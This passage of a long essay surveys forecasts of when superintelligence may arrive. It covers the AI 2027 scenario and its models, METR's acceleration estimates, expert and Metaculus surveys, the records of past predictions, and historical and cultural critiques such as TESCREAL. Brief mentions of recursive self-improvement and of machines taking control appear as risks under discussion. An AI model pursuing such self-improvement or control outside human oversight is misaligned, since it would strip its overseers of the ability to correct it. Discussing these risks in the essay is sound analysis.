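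Slow diffusion could still hold the laboratories back indirectly. They depend on customers and investors to pay for larger computers, and if most firms never earned a profit from AI, that money would eventually run short. Reed's argument about missing real-world experience gives another reason why slow diffusion could hold them back. Neither effect would stop AI from improving quickly at mathematics and programming, where the laboratories can run inexpensive tests without outside help.

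## Forecasts, expert surveys and their track record

To estimate when superintelligence might arrive, forecasters have to combine growth models, test results and reports from inside the laboratories. In late 2026 their estimates ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century. They disagree about AI and also define superintelligence differently.

### How AI 2027 arrives at its dates

The best-known forecast of an early arrival is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming, then its research, and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Scott Alexander is the blogger who later argued with Pinker.

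When the AI 2027 team published its scenario in April 2025, 2027 was their most likely single year, but their medians were later. For example, if a forecaster gives the years 2027 to 2030 chances of 20%, 15%, 12% and 10%, and every later year less, her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

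The dates come from a chain of estimates, which the team has since rebuilt as the AI Futures Model. The model extends a measured trend until it reaches the level of an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then estimates how much such coders would speed up research, and how soon that would lead to more capable AI.

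At first, the trend was METR's time horizons. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two others, the revenue of the leading AI company and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The team trusts uplift most, and the simplest version of its method uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the extra speed had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

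The answer is sensitive to the first two numbers. Keeping the threshold at 20 and starting from August 2026, the same calculation gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2030 |
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | February 2032 |

Neither number is well established. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff surveys gave 1.25 for one model and 4 for another released about seven months later, which would mean that the extra speed doubled every two months. But the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of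 five months, partly to allow for some of these problems and partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

A reader who commented on the update raised the more basic objection that uplift measures people and AI working together, so even a very large uplift doesn't show that the AI could work alone. If programmers still did an essential twentieth of the work, a company might record an uplift of 20 and be unable to dismiss any of them. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which may well be true, but the uplift data can't confirm it.

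Kokotajlo was struck that all three trends gave almost the same date for the automated coder. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same few people guessed the parameters for all three. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased, and Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his numbers.

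In the model, AI automates coding first and then *research taste*, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. AI counts as a *superhuman AI researcher* once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The next milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which the team calls top-expert-dominating AI, or often just AGI. Such AI is far more capable than AGI as *From AGI to ASI* defines it, but still short of superintelligence.

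The August version also counts the time needed to retrain an AI model with each improvement, one of the delays in Ord's mathematics. This makes the fastest explosions less likely. The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the forecasting model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

### The dispute over curve fitting

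In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the original forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It focused on the curve that the AI 2027 team had used to extend METR's trend. The time horizon doubled at a steady rate in one version of the curve, but the team also gave a large share of the weight to a version in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

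Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together take at most another 45 months, however many there are. Titotal pointed out that the starting horizon then hardly matters. Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. The curve gets there in 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in 45 months from one second. A starting horizon 900 times shorter therefore delays the automated coder by only eight months. If every doubling took five months, the delay would be about four years.

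Titotal also argued that there were too few data to favour this curve over others that imply very different forecasts, and that a graph the team had shared did not match the team's model. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, including the one about the graph, and revised the model. He defended the curve's general shape, arguing that an AI that could do any task, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so if AI ever reaches that level, the doublings must speed up at some point.

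That defence is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the date depends on both. The team now largely agrees. Its August 2026 update lists "huge weaknesses" in the use of time horizons, including that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs and that people disagree strongly about the curve. Lifland hadn't relied fully on the original model either. Its forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was December 2028, while his own median was 2030.

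### How the scenario has matched events

AI 2027 made enough specific predictions for the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, to grade them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) divided actual progress on each measure by predicted progress and concluded that, overall, the world had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025.

Results varied widely around the average. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of program repair, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose only to 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph.

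The 65% figure also depends on the method of averaging, which gives each category of prediction similar weight. A simple average of the individual predictions would be 75%, and their median 84%, but almost half of those predictions are about compute. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the measures behind the 65% are far from what AI can do in the real world. An AI 2027 author replied in the comments that one of the lowest scores, for how much AI was speeding up research, was low mostly because the scenario had started from too high a level. The team had since decided that AI was less useful in early 2025 than they had thought.

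In August 2026 the team repeated the exercise and found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which it summarised as 75%. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had caught up, because the team had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects into one, and the leading American companies lacked the protection against skilled criminals that the fictional OpenBrain had.

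Such a grade can be converted into a date. The scenario places full automation of coding at the start of 2027, one and three-quarter years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 2.3 years, until mid-2027, and at 65% it would take 2.7 years, until the end of 2027. These dates assume that progress stays at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace. But progress in the scenario accelerates because AI speeds up research, and if that feedback were weaker in reality, the world would fall further behind the scenario each year. The team also expected growth in compute and staff to slow. With that adjustment, the 65% pace put the period from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

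### The revisions of 2026

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Two changes prompted by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, brought the dates forward. Both forecasters now estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half, and Kokotajlo was so impressed by the model that he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

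Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Previously, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

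Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, though anything from 1.3 to three times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In September Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace. Published models show no clear acceleration apart from a jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this changes once internal models are included.

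Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which would put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

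When an estimate contradicts a model this strongly, the estimate may be wrong as well as the model. Filtering the simulations means assuming that METR's figure is correct and keeping the rest of a model that has just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors but doubted that these would change the main conclusion, and they had not worked out why their earlier forecast was so inaccurate.

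Outsiders can't easily check METR's figure either. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data about two weeks later. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its own progress. One company may be ahead of the other, but if the finding doesn't hold for both leading laboratories, a forecast date that depends on it needs a wider range.

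Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, reacted to the METR report with even more alarm. He saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier and describes the people who make such forecasts as a small community. Many of them revised their dates because of the same report, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the revisions went in the right direction but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He pointed out that when growth is exponential, a small change in the rate can move the date a long way.

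All the team's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Three weeks after the November update, Anthropic announced a delay in pretraining a new model. If such delays spread, the absence of a superhuman researcher in 2027 would not necessarily show that the forecast was wrong.

### What larger groups expect

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Weakly general AI is defined as a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of what pronouns refer to, and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first general AI system must also convince judges that it is human during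 a two-hour conversation with images and sound, answer questions in dozens of subjects, write programs and assemble a complicated model car.

These lists make the questions easy to settle, but they become less useful as AI develops. The car tests robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, while present models easily pass some of the other items. A system might therefore do most office work and still not qualify, or meet every item on the weak list and be unable to hold a job.

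AI Impacts, a research project, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher bar than matching a typical person. In December 2024, researchers gave an even chance of this happening by 2042. The 2,778 researchers who took part in the previous survey, in 2023, had given an even chance by 2047.

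That earlier survey also showed how much the wording matters. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation*, the answer was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The researchers clearly did not base both dates on a single view of the future. The 2042 figure is also old. When the researchers answered, no model could do half of METR's one-hour tasks, but by early 2026 the best model could do half of the 12-hour tasks.

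In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

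The answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%, because 2050 is the median year only for the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, and half of 80% is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% some time after 2050, when AGI has arrived in 62.5% of those cases (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5).

Even the 40% is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the individual forecasts. For example, three people might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 30%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's two estimates gives 27%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%.

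| Who answered | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI preferable to the best human researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A list of language, exam and game tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A harder list, including robotics | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Better than top-tenth professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |

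The definitions explain only part of this gap. The AI Futures Project expects AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks to follow soon after the superhuman researcher, and that milestone is at least as hard as the one the Forecasting Research Institute used. The project gives about even odds of reaching it before 2028. The typical expert on the Institute's panel expects it more than 20 years later, although the panel answered before METR's report.

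AI may be able to do a job before it takes that job over. In comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, readers quote his estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a separate 25% chance that AI would actually be doing half of that work less than three years later. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. One reader offered to bet that employment in such jobs would not collapse by the end of 2027, but Alexander's estimates also make a collapse that soon unlikely, even if AGI arrives by then.

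### What researchers say about the methods

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can be wrong because the methods it assumes never produce AGI. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The panel acknowledged that the term has no agreed formal definition.

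This is the strongest survey evidence for the critics' doubts about present methods, but "current approaches" can mean different things. Doubts about larger models with more pretraining have held up well since the survey, because reasoning training drove much of the later progress. If reasoning training counts as a current approach, the doubts look less secure. A researcher can also expect scaling to fail and a new idea to succeed within a few years, so the 76% figure does not show that respondents think AGI is far off.

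Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025. The group included 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies and nine academics. The interviewers asked for their views, and the reasons behind them, on AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to building the best models and on an intelligence explosion, defined as a process that would eventually need no people. They did not ask when AGI would arrive.

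Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested the following year were likewise better at carrying out research than at having good ideas.

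Someone who works at a leading company has seen unpublished results, but also has reasons to believe in the company's project. One academic said that people who bring up an intelligence explosion with colleagues risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Field and colleagues' interviews can't establish which group judges the evidence better, or reliably show how common each view is in the whole field. They invited 182 people, but only 25 took part, ten of them through personal connections or recommendations. People who think the subject is absurd are also less likely to agree to an hour-long interview.

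In a September 2026 paper, 22 researchers relied on trends rather than opinions. Some of their extrapolations, which they called tentative, suggested that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. That date is not directly comparable with the surveys' dates for AGI, because a system could carry out such projects in AI research and be much weaker elsewhere.

### How the optimists have done

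Predictions that machines would soon match humans have the longest track record, and much of it is poor. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which they still can't do sixty-one years later. The chess forecast suggests that early forecasters were better at judging what computers could do than how long it would take.

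Kurzweil has been more consistent. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI for 2029, which most researchers then thought absurdly early, and he has kept to that date. It now falls between the AI Futures Project's dates and the Metaculus date for a general system. His more detailed forecasts have done less well. He judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct, but volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong found more than half of his 1999 predictions for 2019 strongly false. The two sets cover different years, but the contrast is a reason to prefer independent marking to self-marking, which the AI 2027 team also used.

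Recent predictions by company leaders and other well-known figures have often been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026 and judged four wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The correct forecast was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

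The AI Forecast Ledger picks the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often optimists are right. Some of the failures were also near misses. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code, so Amodei's figure was close for his own company about a year later, though not for the world. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such forecasts, includes one that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than 11 months after the deadline.

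### How the sceptics and the panels have done

The sceptics' record is poor in a different way, because they have usually been right that a given model had a weakness but wrong about how long it would last. Alexander collects examples from Pinker, who he says has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 both joined an argument about why GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker observed that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

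Pinker was wrong each time about whether the next models would overcome the failures of the last ones, though Alexander chose these examples to win an argument. Pinker's doubt about exponential growth is harder to score because the answer depends on the scale, and his claim that knowledge requires experiment doesn't depend on these forecasts.

At least one sceptical forecast has held up. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. By his own count, none had solved more than two even by July 2026. Because he set a number and a date, his prediction could have been proved wrong, unlike a general doubt about AI.

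Panels of experts have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42. In 2026 the Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on politics and economics, where expecting little change is usually a good rule, and that habit may have misled them about AI.

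Forecasters sometimes guess too high, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that survey participants, as a group, expected more progress in 2025 than occurred. For example, they predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best score was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Participants who expected AI to reach the human level before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so some of the overshoot is evidence against early dates. Epoch AI advises against drawing strong conclusions from a single year, since the next may show the opposite.

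AI progress in 2026 surprised forecasters, including some who follow AI closely, by being faster than they expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains one source of error. On programming tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, time horizons were about 20 times as long as on METR's tests, while the forecast had assumed about four times. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, they were only a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. A forecaster who extended a single trend would have underestimated AI on the easily checked tasks and overestimated it on the ordinary ones.

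The sceptics' forecasts for 2027 are also specific enough to check. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls AI 2027 "way off" and predicts that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". People will argue about the word "meaningfully", since AI might already qualify if METR's estimate is correct.

Anthropic's own forecast has an earlier date, with "powerful AI" predicted by early 2027. Amodei uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for committing itself, but judges the prediction unlikely to come true and criticizes the lack of earlier milestones, without which outsiders had no way to tell in the meantime whether Anthropic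 was on course.

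## Historical and cultural studies of why people pursue superintelligence

People have predicted humanlike machines for about seventy years, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Some historians and critics therefore try to explain confidence in superintelligence by studying the people who predict it more than the machines. They point to inherited religious hopes, a group of movements with roots in eugenics, or commercial interest. There is evidence for each explanation, but explaining why people believe something doesn't necessarily give a reason to doubt it.

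### Religious hopes in technical form

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western technology had never fully separated from Christianity. In the ninth century, the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena taught that the practical arts could help people recover some of the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Noble traced this hope from Eriugena through Francis Bacon and other early scientists to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. He relied mostly on what inventors and scientists had written about their own aims. He found AI researchers who hoped to free the mind from the mortal body.

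Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world with the popular books of Kurzweil and of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected people to copy their minds into machines. Both kinds of text describe a bad present, a perfect world to come, and new bodies for those who will live in it. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, which cites Geraci's 2008 article on the subject, both also treat upheaval as a necessary step towards paradise. For his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci also interviewed roboticists and users of the virtual world Second Life. He thought such visions helped AI researchers win prestige and money.

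The comparison suits Kurzweil and Moravec, who do promise a kind of immortality, better than it suits others. Yudkowsky now warns mainly of a catastrophe with no paradise afterwards, and the economists who model research productivity predict neither. The pattern is also general enough to fit predictions that come true. In 1939 Albert Einstein correctly warned President Roosevelt that one bomb of a new type might destroy a whole port. His warning had the scale of a biblical prophecy, but he based it on experiments with uranium.

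In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, traced the fear of rebellious machines to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity. Ball thinks the AI industry has made use of this history. People who have known a story since childhood may well accept it too easily as a forecast, and they may also dismiss a sound forecast because it resembles a film.

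### The seven movements and eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most ambitious historical argument in a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*. Gebru founded DAIR, a research institute independent of the large technology companies. Torres belonged for many years to one of the movements they criticise before turning against it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their thesis, which is that the values motivating much of the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

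The acronym TESCREAL comes from the initials of seven movements.

| Movement | Central idea | Associated person or organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should greatly enhance human bodies and minds | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, from around 1990 | Max More's Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | An intelligence explosion is coming and will transform the world | Ray Kurzweil |
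| Cosmism (modern) | People or their successors should spread through space and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important concerns in ethics | Nick Bostrom |

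Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes how Gebru and Torres investigated these movements. They read the leading figures' writings, collected investigative journalism about projects and money, and used existing histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres begin their account with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. He and his followers wanted people with traits they valued to have more children and other people to have fewer. Many governments enforced the second aim by sterilising people. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people before it repealed its law in 1979, according to a University of Fribourg article. Gebru and Torres distinguish this first wave of eugenics from a second, which developed as genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation.

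The biologist Julian Huxley links eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The University of Fribourg article describes him as an ardent eugenicist and the "intellectual father of transhumanism". Torres argues that early transhumanists took eugenics further because they wanted to create a species superior to humanity as well as a better version of humanity.

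The evidence linking transhumanism to AGI is mostly about individuals. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres gives Bostrom as an example. By Torres's account, Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a singularity and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI and wrote a Cosmist manifesto. Gebru says she expected the connection to eugenics to be subtle and was surprised by how direct it was, because Goertzel wanted AGI in order to create beings beyond the human.

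Gebru and Torres also argue that the attitudes of the first wave survive. They quote prejudiced statements by leading members of the movements and point to favourable citations of Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and IQ. They see the movements' interest in measuring intelligence as another inheritance from eugenics. They also examine who funds the movements. Jaiswal lists Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and several other current or former billionaires who, on this account, share the movements' vision of the future and have together given the movements tens of billions of dollars.

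*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the thesis to AI safety and argues that the future the field's leading thinkers want to protect leaves out Black and other marginalised people. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers trace every concern about controlling advanced AI to eugenics. Tim Dettmers attributes belief in superintelligence partly to habits of thought in Oxford and the Bay Area.

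### How well the lineage holds up

Huxley's part in the history is well documented, but Globaia's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. People who adopted Huxley's word thirty years later did not necessarily adopt his views on heredity. The citations of Murray are better evidence of continuity because they show what some members of the movements have thought more recently.

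The aim of building a general machine intelligence also predates the transhumanist movement. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that the TESCREAL account leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit it. Gebru partly answers this objection in comments to Truthdig, saying that earlier AI research also had eugenicist undertones and that other scholars have traced them back to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence".

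Gebru and Torres are more convincing about who paid for the recent revival of the idea. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, who became one of its first investors, in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky helped start. Gebru adds that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Without such supporters, today's laboratories might have started later or had different aims.

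Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives the most detailed criticism, but first grants that the concept has some use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. But they share many assumptions, including that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose common belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Reading about the seven movements will help an outsider understand arguments in Silicon Valley.

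Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* similarly dismisses TESCREAL as a "lazy concept" that flattens a diverse set of ideas. Gebru and Torres do acknowledge that many AI researchers don't hold these beliefs. They claim that the ideologies still drive the race, which could be true if a few founders and funders set its direction.

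Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever their philosophy. But how much philosophy matters depends on the size of the risk. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people now alive is 800 million, which people can take seriously without a special theory of future generations. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected number is eight, and only someone who gives enormous weight to people not yet born would make AI the priority.

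Gebru recalls an effective altruist who made the second kind of argument to her more than ten years ago, saying that even a tiny chance of extinction would be enough. Brennan replies that people who now organise their lives around AI risk generally think the danger is likely and near. Their published forecasts support Brennan's claim.

Even a perfect history of the idea of superintelligence would not show whether one can be built. Francis Galton, a eugenicist, invented the statistical measure of correlation while studying heredity, and his successor Karl Pearson, also a eugenicist, gave it its standard formula. Researchers now use correlation to detect racial bias in software. The formula's origin doesn't make it wrong, though it is a good reason to check how people use it.

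Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to AGI harms marginalised people and concentrates power, and that engineers should instead build systems with a defined scope. Their genealogy therefore bears mainly on whether superintelligence is worth pursuing. If the people who design a superintelligence have a narrow view of which abilities and which lives matter, others have good reason to worry about what it would do.

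### Inevitability, money and power

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that executives who warn of extinction make themselves seem indispensable, and that a race to build AGI lets them justify almost any spending. He says they can also avoid democratic control by claiming that only they are responsible enough to build it safely.

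O'Sullivan describes a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Companies announce that AGI is coming, and journalists report each new model as a step towards it. Investors and researchers then join in because AGI seems near, and governments hold back from regulating to avoid handicapping their own companies. The result looks like the natural course of technology, although it depends on particular decisions about money and attention.

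Other scholars have studied the language that executives use for this purpose. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses two essays, including one from 2024 in which Altman writes that people "figured out how to melt sand" and ended up with computers that can create ever more capable AI. This account goes straight from sand to superintelligence and leaves out the companies and investors who made the decisions. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds a similar belief among AI executives, that technology drives social change and is the best way to solve any problem. It adds that longtermists, who care about the distant future, may want to build AGI as soon as possible or may fear it.

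These studies show convincingly that superintelligence is not inevitable in the strict sense. Someone has to decide to pay for every data centre, and Anthropic's decision in November to delay training a new model shows that companies can wait. But a forecast that assumes people will keep choosing to build larger systems can still be accurate if enough of them do.

The self-fulfilling prophecy that O'Sullivan describes may make superintelligence more likely. He writes that resources follow the prediction, which leaves fewer for other approaches to AI and makes the predicted future harder to avoid. If superintelligence is possible and money is the main obstacle, a belief that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars brings it closer, however the belief began. O'Sullivan says the real political question is who decides what kinds of intelligence people build, not whether superintelligence will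 emerge.

He also claims that experts have kept human-level AI a fixed distance away, near enough to attract investment and too far away for anyone to hold them to account. This fits much of the twentieth century but not the recent AI Impacts surveys, where the typical date for machines that outdo people at every task was 24 years away in 2023 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Kurzweil has kept to his prediction of 2029, which critics can soon check.

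O'Sullivan cites the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 as a case where money prevailed. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the board resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company was never about saving humanity. The crisis shows that investors and staff could overrule a board whose duty was to the company's mission, but not what any of them believed about superintelligence.

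Ball makes a related argument about definitions. He thinks companies defined AGI by abilities that are measurable and commercially useful, and left out others such as empathy. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their book *The AI Con* (2025), regard even the term "artificial intelligence" as largely a marketing device. They think people who promise paradise and people who warn of extinction both help to sell the technology, because both insist it is powerful. Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, also urges caution about the industry's warnings of extinction and thinks they sound like the plot of a science fiction film.

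### What a statement by an interested party is worth

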